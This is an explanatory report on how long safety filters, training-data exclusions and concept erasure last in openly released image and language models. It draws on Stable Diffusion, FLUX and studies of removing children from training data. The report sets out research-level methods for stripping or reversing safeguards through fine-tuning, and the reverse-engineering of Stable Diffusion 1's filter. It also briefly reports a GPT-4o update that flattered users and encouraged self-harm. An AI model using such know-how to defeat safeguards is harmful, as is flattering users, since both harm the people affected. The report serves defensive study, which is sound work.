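# How long safety filters and training-data exclusions last in openly released generative models

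## What is released, what protects it, and how durability is measured

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, code or biological sequences after training on a large collection of existing ones. Some of what these models can produce is dangerous or illegal, so developers often add safeguards before release. They leave certain material out of the training data, train the model to decline certain requests, or attach a program that blocks certain outputs. How long a safeguard lasts depends heavily on the form of the release. Some developers keep the model on their own machines and sell access to it, while others publish the model itself, which lets anyone who downloads it try to remove the safeguards. A safeguard's durability is measured by how much time, money, data and skill it takes to remove it.

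Openly released models trail the best private ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, according to estimates in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and free to download, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Publishing a model lets outside researchers study it, users keep sensitive data on their own devices, and groups that could never pay for a training run adapt it to a minority language or a medical task. The same access also helps people who want to remove the safeguards.

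### What a download contains

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they mostly determine what the model can do. The code that runs a model is fairly generic. It turns the user's input into numbers, combines them with the parameters in a long series of calculations, and turns the result into words or a picture. The larger of the two language models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gibibytes. It runs on a single graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes.

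An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven degrees of openness, from models that no outsider can access to releases that include the training code and data. Most models that people call "open source" fall between these extremes. The developer publishes the parameters but not the training data, so a downloader usually cannot inspect what the developer left out of it. Some providers also let customers change a closed model's behaviour by retraining it on the provider's servers, but the customer never holds the parameters and the provider can refuse the job.

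Someone who has a model's parameters can run it unmonitored, as often as their hardware allows, and can also change it. Tampering means changing a model's parameters or internal signals in a way that weakens its safeguards, whether or not this is deliberate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists harmful changes, including some that people make for ordinary reasons, such as compressing a model to fit a smaller machine or retraining it on harmless data.

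Developers cannot recall copies of a model they have openly released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for every user. Casper and colleagues point out that the company could not have done this with the larger of its open gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Deleting a model quickly does not help much either. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people already had copies by then, and the model spread from those copies.

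Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users. A developer can also publish a repaired version, but no one has to install it, and a person who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

### Four places for a safeguard

The earliest safeguard is data exclusion, which means leaving chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard survives download in principle, because the user has nothing to switch off. To undo it, the user has to add the missing material.

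A developer can also modify the trained parameters. Refusal training, which comes after the main training run, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Concept erasure, usually called "unlearning" for language models, edits a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Both protections are included in the released file because they are stored in the parameter values, but users can change those values, so the protections may not last. Users can also bypass refusal training without changing the model by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what it was trained to decline. Jailbreaks work on both open and closed models.

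An output filter is a separate program that checks what a model produces and blocks some of it. A developer can release one with the model, and it may help users who want it. Users who don't want it can remove it, because the model runs equally well without it. Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model.

The last place for protections is the provider's own servers, where system-level safeguards include classifiers that screen requests and answers, logs of each customer's activity, identity checks and account bans. None of these safeguards are included when someone downloads the model. OpenAI warns in its model card that businesses building on gpt-oss may have to add their own protections to match those in its hosted products.

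An open release therefore starts with two of the four, the training data and the parameters, and any lasting protection has to come from them. Both are exposed to the same operation.

### Fine-tuning and its cost

During training, the model repeatedly makes predictions on small batches of examples. After each batch, a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, which is called a step. Pretraining, the main run, starts from random parameter values and takes an enormous number of steps because the model has to learn everything from the data, including grammar, arithmetic, and what a hand looks like.

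Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, by the same procedure, on a smaller set of data. The parameters need to change only a little because the model already has nearly everything the new task requires. For example, a model that writes fluent English can learn legal drafting from examples without learning English again.

Fine-tuning a released model takes far less computation and data than training one from scratch. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, or about 240 years on a single GPU. Stable Diffusion 1.x, an early family of open image generators, took tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, put the usual time for fine-tuning such an image model at under an hour on a small GPU. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*,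 trained language models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then attacked them with at most 300 million, which is less than a thousandth as many but still an unusually heavy attack by the standards of the field.

The low cost of fine-tuning is most of the reason to publish a model's parameters, because it lets a small laboratory adapt a model that it could not have built. A safeguard that blocked all fine-tuning would remove much of the benefit of an open release, so defenders want a model that is hard to adapt to the uses the safeguard is meant to prevent but stays easy to adapt to others.

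### Suppressing an ability and never teaching it

How much fine-tuning an attacker needs depends on whether the unwanted ability is still in the model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves the ability in place, so a model that declines to explain something can usually still explain it. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model, and that a little more fine-tuning on a related task revives them.

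Unlearning aims to remove the ability itself, but the record so far suggests that it too mostly suppresses it. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers have consistently undone the leading refusal-training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Developers of more resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of training examples or more. When other teams test those methods, the best hold for several hundred steps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model (the model after pretraining) has it. Models don't organise what they learn in a way that makes one piece easy to remove.

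The argument for data exclusion is that an attacker cannot revive an ability the model never had, and must instead find suitable material and teach the model from it. This argument is strong in theory, but it depends on the ability being truly absent, which is hard to achieve. Filters miss things, and small remnants can be enough. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on English documents with occasional scraps of French in them, and that its researchers could still get basic French out of it. A model may also produce combinations it never saw in training. An image generator, for example, can often put two things it learned separately into one picture, so removing every example of the combination does not remove the ability to produce it.

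The durability of a training-data exclusion also seems to depend on what is excluded. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence to date as suggesting that exclusion works better for whole scientific or engineering fields, because a user would have to teach the model a great deal to restore what it lacks. Excluding toxic language, or examples of compliance with harmful requests, seems to build much less resistance to retraining. Even when a whole field is excluded, a user can sometimes supply the missing knowledge without retraining by pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt.

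In practice the two cases overlap. If the filter was imperfect, fine-tuning partly restores what the model learned from the data that got through and partly teaches it new material, and it may be impossible to tell how much each contributes.

### Measuring the difficulty

Researchers who work on language models tend to count the steps or tokens of hostile fine-tuning that a safeguard withstands. This is a fair way to compare two defences under the same attack, but it can be a misleading measure of how hard an attack is to carry out. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody has established whether finding the training data for it is a serious obstacle.

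Rathi and Radford use another measure, "compute slowdown". They filtered medical text out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, it was about one seven-thousandth of the compute used to train the filtered model. Compute slowdown measures how much the filter weakened the model's grasp of medicine, but not how much effort it would take to restore it, which they tested separately with fine-tuning attacks.

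Creţu and colleagues, who tested what happens when developers remove children from an image generator's training data, measure difficulty in the attacker's time. A model is secure against a given attacker if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, which is zero if the attacker uses it unmodified, and t₂ is the time for one attempt, including checking whether it produced the desired result. Q is the number of attempts needed, and t_max is a limit the developer chooses, such as twenty years.

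If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. Q is the smallest n for which this last probability reaches a chosen level, which Creţu and colleagues set at 95%.

If a model without safeguards produces some unwanted output on one attempt in five, r = 0.2. Thirteen attempts give a 94.5% chance of at least one success and fourteen give 95.6%, so Q is 14. A safeguard that makes success ten times rarer lowers r to 0.02 and raises Q to 149. At ten seconds per attempt, the attacker then needs about 25 minutes instead of about 2, so the tenfold reduction adds less than half an hour. Reaching the twenty-year limit at that speed would require r to fall to about one in 21 million.

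A closed provider may be able to get there, or may not need to. It can lower r with refusal training and filters, slow attempts down, and close the accounts of customers who seem to be looking for a way around the safeguards. The formula assumes that attempts can continue indefinitely, but on a provider's servers they continue only while the provider allows it. A closed release therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make success require more attempts than anyone can make.

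An attacker with an open-weight model can make attempts without outside control, and can also spend time t₁ adapting the model first. Suppose the safeguard reduces r to one in 21 million, but an hour of fine-tuning brings it back to 0.2. The attacker then needs about two minutes for fourteen attempts, so the total time falls from twenty years to about 62 minutes. However rare success is in the published model, the safeguard delays the attacker by little more than the time taken by the fastest adaptation that restores the capability. Creţu and colleagues therefore hold that an open release should aim for a t₁ close to t_max, so that adaptation takes an effort comparable to training from scratch. For image models like Stable Diffusion 1.x, that would mean raising the adaptation time from under an hour to tens of thousands of GPU-hours.

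Each figure from this measure applies only to the attack that produced it. Researchers cannot try every prompt and every method of adaptation, so a low figure means that a fast attack exists, while a high one may only mean that they did not find it. The measure also counts only time, and skill matters at least as much to most people who might try. The skill barrier seems to be falling. According to WYSU's public-radio story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), stripping the guardrails from an open-weight model used to take time and deep expertise but had become far more accessible within a few months. Once one person has adapted a model and put the result online, the next person's t₁ is the time it takes to download it.

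## Stable Diffusion: an optional filter, then a filtered training set

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that turn a written description, or prompt, into an image. Stability AI, a London company, released it to the public in August 2022, when comparable models such as OpenAI's DALL·E were closed. The company relied first on an output filter and then, within three months, on excluding material from the training data.

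### The output filter in version 1

Stability AI announced a limited release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August and released the model publicly twelve days later. Its developers added the safety filter to the code only three days before the public release and did not document how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked this out from the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

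The filter relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. When Stable Diffusion finished a picture, CLIP computed its embedding, and the filter compared this with 17 stored embeddings, each standing for an unwanted concept. The measure was cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, point in nearly the same direction:

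similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Each of the 17 concepts had its own similarity threshold, and the user received a black image if the picture exceeded any threshold. If the picture was close to any of three further embeddings, the filter lowered all 17 thresholds, making it stricter.

The code stored each concept as a set of numbers, without the words they represented. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP, looked for matches, and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two very nearly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three extra concepts represented depictions of children. The filter did not check for violence or gore. Even violent pictures of children passed, because detecting a child only made the check for sexual content stricter.

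Even on sexual content, the filter missed some explicit pictures and blacked out harmless ones. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but none when they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near one of the stored concepts. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) describes a larger run, over a long list of terms, in which the filter blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of the total. Some of those were false alarms, including pictures generated for the term "system clock", and the filter also let explicit pictures through.

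The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit material. The researchers accepted the motive but thought the secrecy did more harm than good. Someone building an app on Stable Diffusion could not tell that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a check for it.

A filter that runs on the user's own machine is optional. Rando and colleagues thought that carefully selecting the training images would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter could, and Stability AI filtered the training images for its next major release.

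### Leaving sexual images out of version 2

Both versions were trained on images from LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned web images, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. The collection was too large to check by hand, so LAION built a classifier that scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be "unsafe", which here mostly means sexually explicit. Like the old filter, the classifier works from CLIP embeddings. Version 2 thus used much the same technique, but applied it to training images instead of the model's output.

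Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1. That is strict, because it also discards many images that the classifier rates as probably harmless. The company then trained the new model from scratch on the remaining images, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*.

*MONET* (2026) describes a more recent open image dataset whose compilers used three automatic detectors of sexual content. When they sorted pictures by the scores from two of these detectors, the pictures changed gradually from clearly harmless to explicit, with no natural place for a threshold. Any threshold strict enough to keep out the explicit pictures would therefore also remove harmless pictures of people, and loosening it would let explicit pictures in.

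The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the reason that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, gave for the exclusion in the company's chat forum: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", means explicit material.) Image models can combine what they learned separately, so a model that can generate both children and sexual content may be able to generate images of child sexual abuse. Mostaque concluded that one of the two had to be excluded, and he removed the sexual material. Creţu and colleagues later tested the opposite choice, removing images of children.

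Many users were angry, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reported accusations of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned a crowdfunding campaign for models without restrictions. The complaints covered more than nudity, because version 2 was also much worse at imitating named artists and drawing celebrities. Mostaque attributed this to a different change: the company had replaced OpenAI's CLIP, which reads the prompt, with an open equivalent whose training data contained fewer artists and celebrities. He denied that the company had removed artists from the training images on purpose. Users at the time often didn't separate the two changes, so the protests don't show how people reacted to the exclusion alone.

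Mostaque also told critics that they could fine-tune the model on explicit images. He said it was hard to remove learned content from a model and much easier to add it, and he compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base on which users put their own toppings. On this view, the exclusion was a default that Stability AI expected some users to change.

At least one study has measured the exclusion's effect on the unmodified model. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave several models the same 4,703 benchmark prompts, which tend to produce inappropriate pictures, often without asking for them. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the pictures from version 1.4 and in 417 of those from version 2.0.

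So the exclusion coincided with a fall of almost half, far short of complete removal. The detector makes mistakes and counts exposed skin that few people would call pornographic, so the 417 pictures overstate how much explicit material remained. We also can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall came from the filter, because the two versions differed in other ways. A clean test would train the same model twice, with and without the filter. Gandikota and colleagues say that training version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, and that needing so much computation makes it hard to trace a change in the model to a change in its data.

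### Version 2.1, and the people who stayed with version 1

Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company conceded that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives. The company reported better anatomy and hands in version 2.1, but the announcement includes neither a measurement of the improvement nor the new filter threshold.

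The company made version 2.1 by fine-tuning version 2.0 on the more loosely filtered images, rather than training a model from scratch. This partly reversed the company's own exclusion, and anyone who had downloaded the model could also fine-tune it.

People who disliked version 2 could also keep using version 1. The clearest evidence of this comes from a case study that Partnership on AI (2024) published two years after the release of version 2. In it, the child-protection organisation Thorn described Stable Diffusion 1.5 as still the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. The exclusion in version 2 did not hinder these offenders, because they already had an older model that suited them.

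It is less clear how many ordinary users stayed with version 1 or trained sexual content into version 2. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes a large community that had modified earlier versions to draw particular styles, real people and pornography and shared the results on hosting sites, but it does not break these down by version.

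### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media, people had verified over a thousand of these images. LAION took the dataset offline, and in August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, an edition without the links it had matched to suspected abuse material.

The reissue helps people who train new models, but it does nothing to the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's machines.

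The discovery also showed that a classifier scoring how explicit a picture looks is a poor tool for finding abuse images, because it can miss some and doesn't distinguish those it catches from other explicit images. Dataset builders therefore also compare images with databases of known abuse material, a method that is precise but finds only images that someone has already identified and recorded. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which presents a large set of captioned images, describes both kinds of check. Its compilers took their images from sources that had already filtered out explicit material, partly with an automatic classifier. They then ran the images from one source through PhotoDNA, a matching service for known abuse images, and put the whole set through Google's Gemini service as an additional safeguard.

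### Stable Diffusion 3 and the drawing of bodies

Stability AI kept excluding sexual images in later models. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the technical paper on Stable Diffusion 3, the company again used automatic detectors to remove explicit content before training. It also removed near-duplicates and images with low scores for visual quality.

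When the company released the medium-sized version in June 2024, users found it remarkably bad at generating people. They posted pictures of mangled hands and of women with upside-down bodies, and The Decoder noted particular trouble with people lying on grass. The many examples from users leave no doubt that the problem existed, but they don't establish how often it occurred.

Many users blamed the filter, arguing that a model trained without images of naked bodies learns too little about the body under clothes. Justin Maier, head of the model-sharing site Civitai, had already made the same complaint about SDXL, Stability AI's 2023 model. In Maier's view, gaps in what a model learns about one part of the body distort how it draws the others. Maier has a reason to favour this explanation, because Civitai's users make a lot of adult material, but it could still be correct.

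The 2022 experience supports the theory, since Stability AI itself had said that the filter for version 2.0 removed too many people. But Techzine pointed out that SDXL Turbo, released the previous November, did not have these problems. Hanno Basse, Stability AI's technology chief, told VentureBeat that the company had made several model and dataset choices for its 8-billion-parameter model that did not suit the 2-billion-parameter medium model. The dataset choices could include the filter, but Basse did not say so. Stability AI had not answered 404 Media's questions, and the site's reporter could not confirm the users' theory.

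Over-strict filtering probably made Stable Diffusion 2.0 worse at drawing people, since Stability AI admitted this was the cause and changed the setting. For Stable Diffusion 3, the same explanation is only a plausible guess. Later in 2024, the company acknowledged in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that version 3's medium model had not fully met its standards.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

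Developers who rely on data exclusion have to train the model again if they discover a problem after training. Gandikota and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in March 2023. They edited a finished Stable Diffusion model so that it stopped drawing a chosen thing, using only the thing's name. Their work began a large literature on concept erasure.

The method exploits the way these models draw. A diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans it up over many steps, predicting at each step how much of the current picture is noise. It can make this prediction with the prompt or without it, and the difference between the two predictions is the prompt's influence on the picture. Gandikota and colleagues kept one frozen copy of the model and trained a second copy towards a new target. For a concept c, such as "nudity", the target was

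target = P(no prompt) − η × [P(c) − P(no prompt)]

where P is the frozen copy's noise prediction and η sets the strength of the erasure. Normally a prompt pulls the picture towards the concept. The edited model has learned to push it the other way by a similar amount. For nudity the researchers changed the parts of the network that do not depend directly on the words of the prompt, so that the erasure would also work when the prompt never mentioned nudity.

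The edit took only 1,000 training steps and suppressed nudity more thoroughly than complete retraining on filtered data. The edited version 1.4 produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts on the same benchmark, compared with 417 for the retrained version 2.0 and 796 for the original version 1.4.

The edit also made the model worse at drawing other things, especially at stronger settings. At η = 1 it removed 83% of nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures by 7%. At η = 10 it removed 92% of nudity, but accuracy fell by 34%. Some concepts were hard to erase completely. When the researchers erased "church", the model tended to leave out the crosses but still draw the building.

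Gandikota and colleagues wrote that even a user with access to the parameters could not circumvent the erasure, and that this made the edited model safe to distribute. They had good reason to prefer their method to a filter that users could remove. But the experiments described so far tested only the images the edited model produced as published, without further fine-tuning.

### Erased concepts return after ordinary fine-tuning

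In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when someone fine-tunes an edited model without trying to restore the erased concept. They applied each of seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the results on randomly chosen material of the same general type that left out the erased concept. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities.

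The table gives their results for version 1.4 on two of the four tasks. The celebrity columns show how often a recognition program identified the erased person. The unsafe columns show how often a classifier flagged pictures after the researchers had erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

| Erasure method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Unsafe content, before fine-tuning | Unsafe content, after |
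|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (Gandikota and colleagues' method) | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 32% | 88% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% | 40% | 85% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% | no usable model | no usable model |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |

For most of the methods, harmless fine-tuning brought the erased celebrities back almost completely. The exception was UCE, whose celebrity erasure hardly changed. UCE calculates a direct change to the parts of the network that connect prompt words to the picture, instead of training the model step by step. Its stability on unsafe content is less impressive because it had removed little to begin with, and the classifier still flagged 65% of the pictures before any fine-tuning. MACE, which combines a direct change with some training, did better on unsafe content, but more than a third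 of the celebrity recognitions returned.

The researchers also found that some fine-tuned models drew an erased object when the user had asked for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

To explain why erased concepts return, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simplified, linear diffusion model. They proved that some of the concept comes back if the directions in which fine-tuning moves the parameters overlap at all with those in which erasure moved them. The proof covers only the simplified model, but it fits what they saw in the real ones. It also suggests that using harmless data doesn't guarantee the concept stays erased, because the outcome depends on which parameters the new training moves.

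These tests used fine-tuning data fairly similar to the erased material. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used data that was much less similar. They erased nudity, guns or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught each edited model to draw one particular dog, using four photographs and 200 training steps. Hobbyists often fine-tune image models this way.

Fine-tuning on images of the dog often brought nudity back. With one common fine-tuning technique, the share of test prompts that produced nudity rose from 28% to 54% for UCE and from 2% to 30% for the newer Co-Erasing method. On prompts designed to get around the erasure, Co-Erasing's share rose from 12% to 77%. These figures overstate nudity somewhat because the detector also counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies. It did so both before and after fine-tuning, however, so this doesn't explain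 the rise.

Guns and Van Gogh's style returned less than nudity did, and for UCE they barely returned at all with that technique. UCE's good results in the earlier study therefore do not hold for every concept. Nudity may be harder to suppress because many different words and pictures lead to it, while Van Gogh's style is mostly prompted by his name.

Li and colleagues think an erasure is easy to lose partly because of where it is stored. The network contains many small units called attention heads, some of which connect the words of a prompt to regions of the picture. Ordinary fine-tuning of the original model leaves certain heads nearly unchanged. When an edited model is fine-tuned, the output of those same heads tends to end up closer to what it was before the edit than the output of other heads does, so an erasure stored in them is easily undone. The researchers' own method, SHACE, leaves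 30 of the most stable heads unchanged and makes the erasure elsewhere.

In tests, the share of prompts that produced a gun after the dog training rose from 0% to 34% without protected heads, and to 6% with them. Tripling the length of the training raised the share with protected heads to only 8%. For nudity, the share rose from 2% to 6%. ResAlign, a rival method also designed to survive fine-tuning, started higher on nudity but rose less, from 12% to 14%.

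These results concern erased concepts that return by accident. The better methods may protect a business that customises a model for its products and doesn't want nudity to reappear, but they have not been shown to stop someone who deliberately tries to restore it. Li and colleagues state that neither SHACE nor any existing method of this type offers a general guarantee against fine-tuning on the erased concept itself.

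### FLUX: several safeguards in one release

Black Forest Labs, a German company founded by former Stable Diffusion researchers, develops FLUX, a leading family of open-weight image models. Its recent releases combine all the approaches described above. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how it applied them to FLUX.2, first released in November 2025. The company filtered several categories of nude and pornographic images from the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known abuse images. After the main training, it fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. It also supplies filters for prompts and images.

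The filters are technically as optional as the one in Stable Diffusion 1, but the licence for the largest open model requires users to run filters or review the output by hand. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company may check at random whether known deployers comply. These checks could work on businesses with a public product, but it is hard to see how they would reach someone running the model privately.

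Before release, the company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack its five FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts, and human reviewers classified the results. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The extra fine-tuning had cut the number by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. These are the strongest results reported by any developer covered here, though the company paid for the test. It also reported vulnerabilities relative to the worst model, not as success rates, so nobody can calculate how many attempts a user would need.

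The smallest and fastest FLUX.2 models did best, which is surprising given other research. Developers often speed up an image model by distillation, training a "student" model to produce in one to four steps what its "teacher" produces in dozens. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, compared fast and slow models from the earlier FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 families and found that the fast ones were often more likely to produce nudity. Erasure also worked less well on the fast models, whether the researchers applied it before or after the speed-up.

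Ziv and Sharif attribute this partly to the fact that a small change in a fast model's parameters can drastically alter its next step, so an edit designed for a slow model doesn't work as intended. Their own erasure method, designed for fast models, lowered the rate of unsafe pictures from FLUX Schnell to 4.6%, while none of the earlier methods they tried got below 16.1%. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test its models before, during and after distillation, which may be why the FLUX.2 versions didn't have the problem. The results may also differ because Ziv and Sharif looked for nudity in general, while Cinder looked for abuse and non-consensual images.

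Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning. The company expects its models to be harder to modify for harmful purposes than others, because an attacker would need more skill, data and computing power. That expectation is reasonable for the filtered training data, but less so for the suppression added afterwards, because four photographs of a dog were sometimes enough to weaken such suppression on older and smaller models.

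## A test of removing children from image training data

Stability AI removed sexual images from its training data, but a developer could instead remove images of children. Child-safety organisations had been recommending a similar measure since 2024. Creţu and colleagues published a test of removing images of children in December 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They knew of no earlier assessment of this approach.

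### The advice and the pledges

Removing only known abuse images is not enough, because image models can combine what they learned separately. The best-known advice on this is in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide that the child-protection organisation Thorn wrote with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. Thorn and its partners ask developers of open models to make "best efforts" to keep children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. They rate the expected impact as "significant", the higher of their two grades, and expect the separation to hinder both people who use a model as released and people who fine-tune it first.

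In April 2024 Thorn (2024) announced that Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI had committed to the guide's principles. A fuller list from Thorn adds Amazon and Invoke. The principles are looser than the detailed advice. Signatories agree to "address the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in their training data, but decide for themselves how to do so, and Meta (2024) said it would apply the principles "as appropriate". Some developers, such as Stability AI, remove the adult sexual content instead of the children. Runway, a video-generation company, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it excludes sexual content involving either minors or adults.

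The US standards agency NIST recommends filtering training data, among other practices, to combat AI-generated abuse images, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Removing all people would be safer still. They cite an earlier model that Nichol and colleagues trained without pictures of people and could not get to draw people. But few users would want an image generator that can't draw people.

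### Finding the children

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors. Some estimated ages from faces, some answered a question about the whole picture, and others used only the caption. The researchers counted paintings, drawings and partial views of a child's body as images of children, along with photographs, because a model can learn what a child looks like from any of these.

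They tested the detectors on two sets of pictures labelled by people. The first, from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Creţu and colleagues, 2025), has 10,000 pictures, 1,675 of which show a child. The second has 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a collection of web images containing faces. The table lists the most sensitive detector of each type.

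| What the detector used | Children found, first set | False alarms, first set | Children found, second set | False alarms, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Here a false alarm is a picture without a child that the detector flagged anyway.

Even the best detector missed about 6% of the children. The researchers estimate that 7% of the pictures in one of their collections show a child. At that share, a billion pictures would include 70 million of children, and the detector would leave in more than four million of them. Another team, Caetano and colleagues, reported a detection rate of 99%, but they left out fictional children and tested only on pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family". A 99% detection rate would still miss 700,000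 of the 70 million pictures.

High sensitivity also required a lot of computation and produced many false alarms. At the speeds the researchers measured, labelling about two billion pictures one after another would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the detector. A large company can divide the work among many machines, so its main obstacle is money. The false alarms are harder to avoid. The detector the researchers finally used removed 27% of the pictures from the first collection, and they estimated that roughly three-quarters of those showed no child.

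### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers then trained image models from scratch in pairs, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version. They started both models in a pair from the same parameter values and presented the images in the same order, so that any difference would come from the filter. Nobody had made this kind of controlled comparison for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

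The researchers could not legally or ethically test whether the models could generate abuse images, so as a proxy they asked the models to draw a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual content because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer sees that person as a child. People recruited online rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child with glasses, and the researchers counted a picture as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident.

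After filtering, a user needed 12 attempts with the smaller collection and 9 with the larger for a 95% chance of at least one success. These numbers fell to 9 and 7 when the researchers automated the search for effective prompts. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of somewhat more than one in five. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a report from Creţu's research centre, estimates that filtering adds up to about ten attempts. A GPU generates a picture in seconds, so the extra attempts take a few minutes at most.

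The filter had a larger effect on age. Raters put the average age of the children at about seven and a half for the unfiltered models and about fifteen for the filtered ones. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, Creţu and colleagues found a gap of at least six years, whichever way they prompted the filtered models. The count of 12 attempts doesn't reflect this, because it treats pictures of a fifteen-year-old and a seven-year-old as equal successes. Both are legally children, but the filtered models had evidently lost much of their ability to draw young children. A measure that required a young child would have made the filter look stronger.

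### Fine-tuning a filtered model

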